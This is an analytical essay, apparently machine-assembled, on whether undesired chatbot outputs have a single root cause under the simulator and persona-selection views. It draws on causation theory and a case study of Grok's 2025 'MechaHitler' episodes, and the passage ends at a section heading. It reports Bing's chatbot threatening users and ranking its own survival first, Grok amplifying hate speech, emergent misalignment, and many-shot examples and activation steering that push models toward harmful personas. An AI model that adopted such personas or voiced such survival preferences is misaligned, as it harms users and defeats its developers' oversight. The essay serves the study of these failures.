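# Does an Undesired Output Have a Single Root Cause if Language Models Simulate Many Personas?

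## The simulator view of language models

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these networks into chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which sometimes produce outputs the companies did not want, such as a threat, a made-up fact or a declaration of love to the user. Engineers usually respond by looking for the cause and removing it. The simulator view casts doubt on this approach. On this view, the network predicts what many different characters would say, and has no beliefs or aims of its own. An undesired output may therefore belong to one of those characters without indicating any single fault in the system as a whole.

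### Prediction and training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(w_{n+1} | w_1 … w_n). Given the tokens w_1 to w_n, called the context, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again, repeating this for each token in the reply. Because each draw is usually random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

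Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities fit real text. For each token, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Across trillions of tokens, the penalty stays low only if the network learns the regularities in the text, from spelling to the rules of chess.

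A base model is a network that has had only this training, and it continues documents. If the document so far is a question, the continuation may be an answer, but it may also be more questions, because the document could as plausibly be an exam paper as a help page. A user can still get a rough assistant out of a base model through careful prompting alone. The user opens the document with a description of a helpful, knowledgeable assistant and some sample dialogue, so that the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would say next.

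Post-training makes the arrangement more dependable. Developers train the base model on examples of good replies and reward replies that human raters or another model rate highly. Every well-known commercial assistant has gone through some version of this process. The simulator view began as a description of base models only, so the difference between base and post-trained models matters a great deal for what follows.

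### Why prediction calls for a model of the speaker

Who is speaking affects which word comes next, so a network that predicts text well needs some representation of the speaker. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 a story about a character named Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf together in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model continued it with Pat predicting that both would fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, Pat predicted that the bowling ball would land first, and the model's text went on to correct the mistake. The same network, with the same knowledge of physics, produced different predictions because the story described Pat differently.

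That version of GPT-3 had already had some training to follow instructions, so the Pat example illustrates the point but doesn't prove it for base models. Andreas also ran a cleaner test on a toy scale. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author: some believed one set of propositions (A), some believed a different set (B), and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, and the text didn't state the author's type. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles only to predict them. Of the articles it then generated, 31 per cent fitted an A author throughout, 33 per cent fitted a B author, and 36 per cent fitted only an author who believed everything. Halfway through an article, a simple linear readout of the network's internal state identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the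 starting state to the average for A articles, the network produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time.

So training on prediction alone had given this network a usable representation of authors, without being given any explicit information about them and even though the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent. Andreas acknowledges that larger models trained on web text do this less cleanly. His paper opens with a sample of model output that fits no consistent author or character. Its narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls that her mother always made it for her as a child.

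### The simulator and its characters

The best-known statement of the simulator view is *Simulators* (janus, 2022), published three months before Andreas's paper by a pseudonymous writer then at Conjecture, an AI safety company. In it, janus wanted to explain what kind of system GPT-3 was. Earlier writing on AI risk had offered a few categories: agents, which pursue a goal; oracles, which answer questions truthfully; and genies, which carry out commands. GPT-3 could behave like any of these when prompted to, but it did not consistently behave like any of them. For example, janus quotes a user who got a correct answer by telling the model to simulate a supersmart version of itself, an instruction that an oracle would not need.

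The category that janus proposed instead, the simulator, rests on an analogy with physics. The laws of physics govern everything people do, but nobody attributes a person's goals or a student's wrong exam answers to those laws. In the same way, janus distinguishes the simulator from its simulacra. The simulator is the trained network, with its rule for getting from one token to the next. The simulacra are the characters and scenes that unfold when the rule runs on a prompt. Characters can have beliefs and goals, but "none of these simulacra are the algorithm itself". A single story may contain two characters with opposite aims, and the network predicts both equally well.

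janus rejects the view that the network is still an agent, one that wants only to play parts convincingly. An agent that wanted to predict well should try to make its task easier, for instance by steering conversations towards predictable text, and it should resist being switched off. Prediction training encourages neither behaviour. The network does not generate conversations during that training, and the training scores each prediction only against the next real token, not on its consequences.

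This is a good argument about what the training rewards, but janus makes the whole account conditional on the network having turned out as the training objective would suggest. The evidence in *Simulators* is also mostly long personal experience with GPT-3, with no controlled experiments. Most importantly here, the original account concerned only models trained to predict. janus defines a simulator as a model trained with a predictive objective, and contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its behaviour and is commonly part of post-training. *Simulators* appeared in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT made post-trained assistants the kind of language model that most people know.

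### Role play

Shanahan and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots the following year. They wanted to use ordinary words such as "believes" and "intends" about a chatbot without implying that it has a humanlike mind, so they proposed saying that the chatbot plays the role of someone who believes and intends. In the simple version of this view, the chatbot plays one character, which the opening prompt describes and the conversation gradually fills in. In their more careful version, which is closer to janus's view, the chatbot maintains a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

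Shanahan and colleagues explain the careful version with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on an object at the start. They give no counts, though the test is easy to repeat. They also point out that a system could commit to an object by first writing it down in a hidden monologue, so not everything built on a language model must lack this commitment. They claim that characters work like the object in the game, with the conversation narrowing down who is speaking when it may have been nobody in particular at the start.

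Shanahan and colleagues' main example of an unwanted output is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Users reported that it threatened one of them with blackmail, professed love to another, and told a third that it would probably put its own survival before his. Shanahan and colleagues explain these conversations as role play. Fiction is full of rejected lovers and of machines that turn on people to save themselves, so a conversation that drifts towards one of those plots makes the matching character more probable. In their view it is role play "all the way down", with no other speaker under the character who has an agenda, so they think it is a mistake to treat such conversations as evidence of what the model is really like.

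They treat false statements the same way, since replies that look equally wrong can have quite different explanations. A chatbot may invent an answer because nothing in the network determines one. It may give an outdated answer that its training data support, as when a model whose data stop before the 2022 World Cup final names France as world champions. Or it may be playing a character who lies. A developer can tell these apart by generating the reply many times. Invented answers vary widely from run to run, while outdated ones hardly vary. A lie may also stay consistent across runs, but it tends to change when the questioner poses as someone with different knowledge, because a competent liar adjusts the story to the listener.

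It is less clear how far the simulator view applies to today's assistants. The paper's stated focus is the base model, but the Bing chatbot was a commercial product, not a bare base model. The paper says that the effect of reinforcement learning on this view is unclear, and that the line between simulator and characters may begin to break down. It still describes post-trained systems in terms of role play on the grounds that this is useful, which is a weaker claim than the one it makes about base models.

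### The persona selection model

Scott Alexander had already given a bolder answer in *Janus Simulators*, a January 2023 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He proposed that ChatGPT was still a simulator, and that reward training had merely left it simulating one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, have since developed this idea at length in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They do not claim the idea is original, and they credit janus, Andreas and Shanahan among others.

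A persona is a simulated character whose traits, views and style a language model can predict, which lets the model write as that character. This view has two core claims. The first is that during pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text, the network learns to simulate a wide variety of personas drawn from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data. The second is that post-training then refines one persona in particular, the Assistant, which is the character users mainly deal with when they talk to a chatbot. The Assistant in this sense is distinct from the product, which is the whole system, including the network that predicts what the Assistant would say.

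The more formal version of the account in *The persona selection model* treats post-training as evidence about who the Assistant is. In a base model, the character behind that label could be helpful, rude or manipulative. Training on a reply y to a prompt x makes the versions of the Assistant that would have given that reply more probable and the others less so. The paper uses this account to explain emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code.

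Where post-training does not determine a model's output, the output depends on the pretraining prior, meaning the expectations that the network formed from its original text corpus. Marks and colleagues show this with Claude Opus 4. They asked it what set it apart from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would favour this goal. But paperclips are a stock example in writing about machines that take over the world, and the sentence had to be completed with an AI's secret goal. An undesired output like this reflects what people have written about AI, and need not reflect any plan that the model had before the researchers wrote the opening words.

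The persona selection model differs from janus's older view by giving one persona, the Assistant, a privileged place. For janus, no character was privileged, and the prompt determined which one appeared. In the persona selection model, the Assistant is the default, developers have shaped it on purpose, and its traits are a main determinant of what users see. When an output goes wrong, a developer therefore has something specific to examine: what the training has implied about the Assistant's character.

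Marks and colleagues acknowledge limits to the Assistant's privileged status. Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants rather than a single persona that is coherent in every context, and the conversation changes how likely each one is. A prompt with many examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests can make it agree to the next one, because the examples are strong evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything. They also do not claim that the persona accounts for all of an assistant's behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, leaves open whether post-training also gives the network goals that belong to no persona, and whether the account will hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive. Post-training grew a good deal during 2025, and the researchers' impression is that the account predicted behaviour no worse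 at the end of that year.

If a language model could produce only the Assistant persona, a bad output would be a flaw in that one character, and the developer could try to correct it. If the model were a pure simulator with no default persona, the same output would be one of countless things it can predict someone saying. Post-trained models seem to have both a strong default persona and the ability to simulate many others. When such a model says something monstrous in one conversation and nothing of the kind in the next, it is unclear whether there is one thing in it to repair.

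## What counts as the root cause of an output

Whether there is one thing to repair in a model depends partly on what counts as a cause. Philosophers and accident investigators have argued about this for decades, and some of their distinctions help explain how a developer and its critics can name different causes for the same chatbot output and both be partly right.

### Changing one thing at a time

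On one widely used account, X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else that affects Y, would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys several versions, including one that the philosopher James Woodward published in 2003. Much of the difficulty is in changing nothing else. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, so pushing the needle down by hand does not bring the storm. Patients who take a useless drug may still recover faster because receiving treatment helps them.

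Woodward therefore sets four conditions on a proper test, which he calls an intervention. The intervention alone must fix the value of X. It must affect Y only through X. Whatever causes the intervention must not affect Y except through X. The other causes of Y must stay the same, except for any that lie between X and Y.

With a chatbot, X might be one line of the system prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation, and Y might be whether the reply contains a threat. The developer deletes the line, keeps everything else the same, and reruns the conversation. Engineers call this an ablation. The method suits chatbots because a developer can rerun a conversation thousands of times, unlike a plane crash. But if the developer also installs a new model before rerunning the conversation, they won't know which change made the difference.

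Because replies are partly random, the effect of the line is a difference between two rates:

effect = E[Y | do(x), B] − E[Y | do(x′), B]

Here Y is 1 for an undesired reply and 0 for any other, so its expected value E is the rate of undesired replies. The line is present in x and absent in x′, "do" means that somebody set it that way, and B stands for the background circumstances. Suppose that 40 replies in 1,000 contain a threat with the line and 2 in 1,000 without it. The line then adds 3.8 percentage points, but only in that background. It might add nothing in friendlier conversations. And if the rate is 40 in 1,000, chance alone may explain why one reply contains a threat and the next does not.

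### Conditions that work together

Most effects need several factors at once. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The house could have caught fire without it, for example if someone had knocked over an oil stove. Nor was the short circuit enough by itself, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. According to Mackie, the experts mean that the short circuit was a needed part of a set of conditions that together were enough for the fire, and that no other such set was present. He calls this an inus condition, because it is an insufficient but necessary part of a set that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, a fire occurs if and only if

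(A and B) or C

where A is the short circuit, B is the rest of its set, and C covers every other set that would start a fire. The experts can be right about A without being able to list everything in B and C. That matters for chatbots, where a complete list is out of reach. Mackie's sets guarantee their result, however, and a chatbot's replies are partly random, so for a chatbot a sufficient set has to mean one that makes the output likely.

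On this definition, the flammable material caused the fire just as much as the short circuit did. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call such views egalitarian. If an email was sent only because its author pressed "send" and electricity reached the laptop, both count equally as causes. In ordinary speech people pick one, and Mackie thinks they can because a causal question usually contains an unstated comparison.

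Mackie's example is a man with skin cancer. If we ask why he developed it now when he hadn't before, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If we ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, the answer can't be radiation, but it may be something in his constitution. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the causal field, and a factor that is the same throughout the field can't explain why the cases differ.

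### Near and distant causes

Causes form chains, and the nearest cause is not always the best one to remove. Mackie discusses a crime by two men, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent others if they had not gone. Smith and Jones caused the crime, but stopping them would not have prevented it. Mackie allows that the criminal organisation might be a "deeper cause". For the purpose of repairing a chatbot, a root cause is a factor whose removal would stop an output across a stated range of contexts, not only in the observed case.

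Backups like the boss's other men can mislead an experimenter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gene that produces a trait while a second, inactive gene would produce it if the first were switched off. Switching off the first gene therefore changes nothing visible, and the gene looks irrelevant. To see its effect, a geneticist has to keep the second gene inactive while varying the first. Similarly, a developer might delete an instruction, see the same bad replies because another part of the prompt has taken over, and wrongly conclude that the instruction had no part in the original ones.

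A root cause need not be enough by itself to produce an output. In Mackie's example of yellow fever, the virus makes only people without immunity ill, but every case requires it, so keeping it out of people's blood would prevent the disease. A short circuit is involved in only some house fires, and better wiring would not prevent those started by oil stoves. An output with many contributing factors can therefore still have a root cause, provided that one factor is present in every route to the output. The network itself is present in every route, but switching it off would end the good outputs as well as the bad ones. A useful root cause has to be something a developer can remove while the rest keeps working.

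A similar test applies when a chatbot produces several kinds of bad output. Threats and slurs might have a common cause, as the barometer reading and the storm do, or independent causes. If they have a common cause, intervening on it should make both less frequent. If only the threats decline, the slurs have at least one other cause.

### The dispute in safety engineering

Accident investigators have an established routine for finding root causes. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025), a critical post about software failures, summarises a guide from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The guide separates an accident's immediate cause, the most obvious reason it happened, from underlying causes in the organisation. Root causes, usually failures of management or planning, give rise to both. The guide compares this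 sequence to falling dominoes, and a superficial fix to cutting a weed without digging up the root. It also accepts that accidents have many causes, and it treats "operator error" as a poor conclusion for an investigation.

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Cook calls naming a root cause after an accident "fundamentally wrong". Hospitals and power stations have many layers of defence, so a disaster requires several small failures at once. Each is necessary, but none is sufficient alone, so Cook concludes that investigators cannot isolate one as the root cause. He thinks they name one anyway because of a social need to blame something specific.

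Cook's account of an accident is structured much like Mackie's account of the fire, but Mackie draws a milder conclusion. He thinks people can properly call the short circuit the cause, as long as they know which comparison they have in mind. Cook's premise also does not rule out a factor like the yellow fever virus, which cannot produce the disease alone but is present in every case.

Cook's practical argument is stronger. The hidden flaws in a complex system change constantly, so the same accident is unlikely to happen again even without a fix. A narrow remedy therefore prevents very little, and it adds complexity that can cause new failures. The Surfing Complexity post makes the same point about software. After an incident in which components A and B interacted badly, the next one may come from D and E.

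The claim that accidents rarely repeat applies less well to chatbots than to hospitals, where exactly the same circumstances seldom recur. A chatbot can run the same faulty instructions in thousands of conversations within hours, so removing them can prevent many near-identical failures. The warning about complexity also applies to chatbots, since each instruction a developer adds to a prompt can interact with all the others.

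The engineer Nancy Leveson and the safety scientist Sidney Dekker make a related criticism in Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents*, where they say that assuming an accident has a root cause gives "an illusion of control". Their example is a report that blames a badly designed valve and recommends replacing it. If nobody asks how the design got through review, the same process will let through other bad parts, and the company will keep fixing them one at a time. They want investigators to establish what happened, then who or what brought it about and how, and finally why the wider system allowed it. They mostly object to stopping too early. The British regulator's guide also places root causes in management, so the two sides are closer on that point than their language suggests.

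Someone can name a single root cause and still accept that many factors contributed. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that people's norms, meaning their sense of what is usual and what is right, affect which alternatives they consider relevant and therefore which factor they call the cause. After a fire, people ask what would have happened without the short circuit, but few ask what would have happened without oxygen. This habit can help people assign blame, as Cook fears, but it can also direct attention to something an engineer can change. "The root cause" then means the best place to intervene. This claim is useful because it can turn out to be false. If the failures continue by other routes after the repair, the engineer picked the wrong place or overstated what fixing it would achieve.

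### Levels of explanation for a chatbot

A developer who wants to stop an undesired output can intervene at six or more levels, ranging roughly from the conversation to the company that built the product.

| Level | What it covers | An example of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and retrieved text | The system prompt, and any posts or web pages that the product puts into the context | Delete one line of the prompt |
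| Persona | The traits of the character the model is writing as | Make the Assistant less eager to please |
| Persona selection | Why that character has more weight than others in this context | End a long conversation before it drifts into a love story |
| Internal representation | The activity in the network that corresponds to the character or trait | Suppress that activity while the model runs |
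| Training data and rewards | What the network learned to predict, and which replies developers rewarded | Remove hateful text from the data and train again |
| The developer's process | How the company tests and approves changes | Require tests before a new prompt goes live |

A single output can have a correct explanation at each of these levels. For example, an instruction may give more weight to an abrasive character. The network can represent that character because its training data contained many such people, and the instruction may have reached the public because nobody tested it before release.

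A simple ablation can't show how the levels connect, because deleting an instruction measures its total effect by every route. To learn whether the instruction acts through the persona, a researcher would have to vary it while holding the persona fixed by a separate intervention. If the output still changed, the instruction would also be acting by some other route. Two routes can have opposite effects that cancel out, so deleting the instruction may change nothing even though it was acting through both. Holding a persona fixed is much harder than deleting a line of text, which is one reason companies usually have more to report about prompts than about personas.

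### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on his social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic stereotypes and called itself MechaHitler, the name of a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Grok made other posts without such encouragement.

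xAI published its explanation late that Friday, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to code upstream of the bot had brought a set of discarded instructions back into use. The change was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. The company said it had then run "multiple ablations and experiments" and traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as blunt and unafraid to offend the politically correct. Another was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The last was to reply like a human and keep things engaging, without repeating what the post had already said.

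According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances to give an engaging answer, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech, instead of answering responsibly or refusing. xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

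Ablation is the right kind of evidence for this claim, and the timing fits too. But the evidence all comes from xAI, whose statement doesn't include the rates of bad replies with and without each line. The posts stopped after the repair, but that adds little because xAI changed more than the old instructions. It also "refactored the entire system", in its own words, and had already announced that it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. Grok's replies first described the name as "pure satire" and later cited a bug. These explanations don't help either, because a chatbot can produce them without any access to the cause.

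If xAI's account is accurate, it is a good explanation of why Grok's behaviour changed that day. The causal field is Grok's behaviour over the surrounding days. As far as xAI's account goes, the network was the same before and after 11 p.m. on 7 July, so the network cannot explain the difference, but the change to the instructions can.

Asking "Why that content?" means comparing Grok's replies with other blunt, engaging and human-sounding replies the same instructions permitted. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Some of the content came from the threads, which the instructions told Grok to reflect. The rest had to come from what the network had learned. The data ethicist Patrick Hall told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because developers first train these models on unfiltered text from the internet. xAI's ablations varied the prompt but kept the network fixed, so they cannot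 show that the network played no part. A better test would be to give several companies' models the same three lines and threads. If only Grok praised Hitler, something in its training would be part of the cause.

Even before xAI's statement, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who had worked at Twitter, doubted that a prompt could explain the episode. He told Engadget, for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that a change in training was a more likely cause. He said that relying on a system prompt alone to keep Grok away from Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Messing was discussing a different line, an instruction from the previous weekend's update not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Many people online blamed that line, which xAI deleted on 8 July.

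It was not among the three lines that xAI later named, and a version of it that asked for empirical evidence appeared in the revised prompt that The Decoder described after the repair. This suggests the line was not enough by itself to produce the posts, though it may have contributed alongside the old instructions. Messing's guess about a change in training looks weaker given xAI's account of the timing. His broader point still holds, because a model that three careless lines can turn into an admirer of Hitler was already fragile, and xAI's account does not explain why.

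Musk's explanation was closer to Messing's than to his company's. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. He was describing a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. If he was right, deleting the three lines removed one trigger for that tendency but not the tendency itself. Messing thought this explanation had some validity but could not account for all the posts.

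The Decoder called xAI's account "a flimsy excuse" and traced the affair further back, to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into a chatbot that would otherwise often contradict him. This may explain why xAI wrote instructions about political correctness, but not why the trouble began late on 7 July.

xAI's process is also a candidate. In May 2025, after Grok had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, the company blamed an unauthorised modification to its prompt. Twice in about two months, then, a change to Grok's instructions had reached the public and produced extreme output. Weak checks on such changes would be a common cause of both incidents, and Leveson and Dekker would look there first. xAI's statements do not describe those checks, so this remains a plausible inference.

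### MechaHitler as a surname

Within days, the name "MechaHitler" reappeared in a different version of the chatbot, Grok 4. In a statement on 15 July, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, xAI acknowledged that Grok 4 could give this name when people asked for its surname. The company explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI also said that when people asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree.

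In Mackie's terms, this output belongs to C, the other sets of conditions that are enough for the result. In xAI's account, it came from a question about identity, a search tool and a page of search results, with no hostile thread and none of the three lines. Removing the old instructions could not have prevented it, even if xAI was right about their role on 8 July. The two episodes are still linked, because the posts of 8 July made the name famous and so helped to put the meme on the web. The change of 7 July was therefore probably a distant cause of the surname too, but once the meme was on the web, xAI could no longer stop the effect by undoing that change.

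The repair also differed, because this time xAI added instructions. For questions about Grok's identity or preferences, xAI told the model not to trust outside sources and to "represent the identity you already know". It later added "even when asked" to the end of the instruction not to search in such cases. For questions of opinion, xAI told the model to do its own analysis and not rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder reported that xAI also intended to correct the searches for Musk's views in the model itself, which would be a deeper repair than changing the prompt.

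On 8 July Grok took its tone from the users around it, and a week later Grok 4 took its name from a web page. In both cases, outside text seems to have determined the chatbot's character, as the simulator view would predict. If a readiness to accept such cues caused both failures, training against it should make both kinds rarer, while a ban on searching would stop only the second. A researcher could test this by planting harmless invented names, some in search results and some in users' posts, and counting how often the model adopts them before and after the training.

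## The argument that there may be no single cause

Grok's two failures in July 2025 may share a deeper cause even though their immediate causes differed. But someone who accepts the simulator view has a general reason to doubt that similar failures must share a cause at all. The argument has four premises:

1. The network predicts text by giving each persona a weight that depends on the context, and combining what those personas would say.
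2. Beliefs and values belong to the personas, not to the network.
3. Similar extreme outputs in different contexts can come from different personas.
4. A root cause must account for an output across a stated range of contexts, not only in the observed case.

So an extreme output that recurs in different contexts may have no root cause.

Premise 2 rules out the most obvious common cause, a hateful belief held by the network itself. Such a belief could affect any persona's output, and changing it would correct them all. Whether beliefs belong to the personas is a separate dispute.

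Premise 3 has some direct support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini that researchers had rewarded for giving incorrect advice. In their written reasoning, these models sometimes mentioned characters other than ChatGPT, including "AntiGPT" and an "edgy persona". Mentioning a character doesn't prove that the character produced the answer. The models were also all trained in a similar way, which suggests that one cause can act through several personas.

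The premises support only the conclusion that there *may* be no root cause. To show that there is none, the argument would need a fifth premise, that the contexts share nothing else that produces the output. The main objection is that they do share something else that produces it.

### The argument as a formula

Premise 1 has a standard mathematical form:

p(y|c) = Σ_z p(z|c) p(y|z,c)

Here c is the context, y is a possible reply, z is a persona, and Σ_z is the sum over all personas. The persona weight, p(z|c), is the share of the prediction that persona z contributes in context c, and p(y|z,c) is the probability that persona z would give reply y in that context. The probability of a harmful reply is therefore a weighted average of the personas' own probabilities of giving one.

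The formula separates two steps. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) calls them "infer latent" and "condition on the latent", where a latent is something the text doesn't state but a reader can work out. *R²A* (2026), a paper on giving models a chosen persona, calls them persona selection and persona realisation. Either step can lead to a harmful output, because the model may give too much weight to a bad character, or a character it should be using may behave badly.

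*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), uses an early version of the formula to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In their account, the examples make one hidden concept, roughly "text that gives people's nationalities", much more probable than the others. They proved that with enough examples the model's prediction comes to follow the right concept, provided that the concepts are distinct enough and the training text has an idealised statistical structure. They also trained small networks on artificial text and found that its hidden concepts were crucial to learning from examples. These concepts were closer to topics and formats than to characters, but the same mathematics applies if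 z is a persona.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, apply the formula to speakers, with z covering a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. They think it describes base models well but assistants poorly, because post-training makes the personality part of z largely independent of the context and only things like goals still vary. If personality were completely fixed, premise 3 would fail for assistants, since the same character would be speaking in every context.

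Kang and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models on real conversations. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, while the post-trained models predicted their own replies far better than human ones. This is good evidence that post-training narrows the range of voices, but it comes from ordinary dialogue, where a persona with a weight of one in a thousand would hardly affect the averages. Such a persona could still account for many extreme outputs, because those are also rare.

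### A worked example

Suppose a model has only three personas. The Assistant never produces harmful outputs. A provocateur who likes to shock people and a rogue AI of the kind found in fiction each produce them half the time. Users meet the model in either a heated forum thread or a drama about an AI facing shutdown. All the numbers are invented.

| | Assistant | Provocateur | Rogue AI | Overall harmful rate |
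|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona's own harmful rate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Weight in the forum thread | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Weight in the shutdown drama | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 5% |

In the thread, the formula gives 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05. In the drama, the two bad personas are swapped and the total is the same. A developer who counted only harmful outputs would see the same failure at the same rate in both.

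Suppose that the developer studies the thread, finds the provocateur and deletes it. The remaining weights no longer add up to 1, so the developer renormalises them by dividing each by their sum. In the thread, the rogue AI's weight becomes 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011, and the harmful rate falls to about 0.55 per cent. In the drama, its weight becomes 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, and the rate falls only to about 4.5 per cent. The provocateur therefore explained nearly all of the harmful output in the thread but only a small part of it in the drama, as expected from premise 3. A developer who tested the repair only on forum threads would wrongly think that it had worked everywhere.

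Even the success in the thread depends on the assumption that renormalising divides the provocateur's weight among the other personas in proportion to their existing weights, so nearly all of it goes to the Assistant. In a real network, it might go to the most similar persona instead. If all 0.09 went to the rogue AI, the rate in the thread would stay at 5 per cent, and the rogue AI would be a backup cause, like the geneticist's second gene.

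### Selection as a shared cause

The same example also provides the main objection to the argument. Suppose the developer leaves both bad personas alone and raises the Assistant's odds against the two combined tenfold, from 9:1 to 90:1 in each context. The bad personas then share a weight of 1/91, and the harmful rate falls to about 0.55 per cent in both the thread and the drama.

One change fixed most of the problem in both contexts without the developer needing to know that either bad persona existed. So a model can have many personas without its undesired output having many causes. Every persona affects the output through the same selection step, and too little weight on the Assistant is part of the explanation in both contexts. In this respect, the low weight is like the virus in Mackie's yellow fever example.

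A defender of the argument could reply that the developer has only outweighed the two causes, not removed them. But on the interventionist account of causation, the Assistant's odds are as much a cause as those two, because changing them changes the output in both contexts by a predictable amount. The more serious difficulty is that the example assumes the odds rise tenfold in every context. If the developer trained the model only on forum threads, the Assistant's odds might rise tenfold there and hardly at all in the drama. The premises and the formula can't determine how far the effect spreads, so it has to be measured.

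### What more context can undo

Selection also depends on the context, and contexts can change after the repair. Let A be the Assistant, r the rogue AI, and e some further text that follows the context c. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives:

p(r|c,e) / p(A|c,e) = [p(r|c) / p(A|c)] × [p(e|r,c) / p(e|A,c)]

The left side is the odds of the rogue AI against the Assistant after the new text. It equals the odds before that text multiplied by a second ratio, which measures how much better the new text fits the rogue AI than the Assistant.

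In the shutdown drama, the rogue AI's odds against the Assistant were originally 1 to 10. The developer's repair made them 1 to 100. If the drama then continues with text that is ten times likelier from a rogue AI than from the Assistant, the odds return to 1 to 10. The harmful rate rises to about 4.6 per cent, slightly below the original 5 per cent because the provocateur stays suppressed. Because the repair changed the odds by a fixed factor, a long conversation can offset it by adding more evidence for the rogue AI.

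Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested how well a real model follows this arithmetic. They used a small post-trained model from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and asked it whether various statements were things it would say. The statements were typical of five personas that the model usually rejects, such as a psychopath and a moral nihilist. The researchers varied how many earlier exchanges in the context showed the model answering as that persona, up to 128. They also varied steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal activity while it runs, in this case a direction that made the persona more or less likely. The results fitted a simple equation:

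log-odds of the persona = b + a·m + k·N^s

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, k and s are constants fitted to the data. Because the steering and context terms are added, steering against a persona means the model needs more examples before it switches, but does not cancel their effect. On data left out of the fitting, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

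The equation also favors the developer in one way. Because the exponent s is below 1, each further example counts for less than the one before. The more examples a persona already needs, the more the same amount of steering adds to that number.

The pattern broke down when steering was very strong, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. Each experiment involved only two options, the persona and its absence, so it couldn't show what happens when several bad personas compete.

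By the odds argument, a repair that raises the Assistant's odds tenfold is useful in contexts that supply less than tenfold evidence against the Assistant, and most ordinary requests may be like that. It does not fix the root cause for every possible text. A developer who claims to have fixed a root cause should therefore say which kinds of conversation the repair covers and how much evidence against the Assistant it has withstood.

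### A theorem about behaviours that keep some weight

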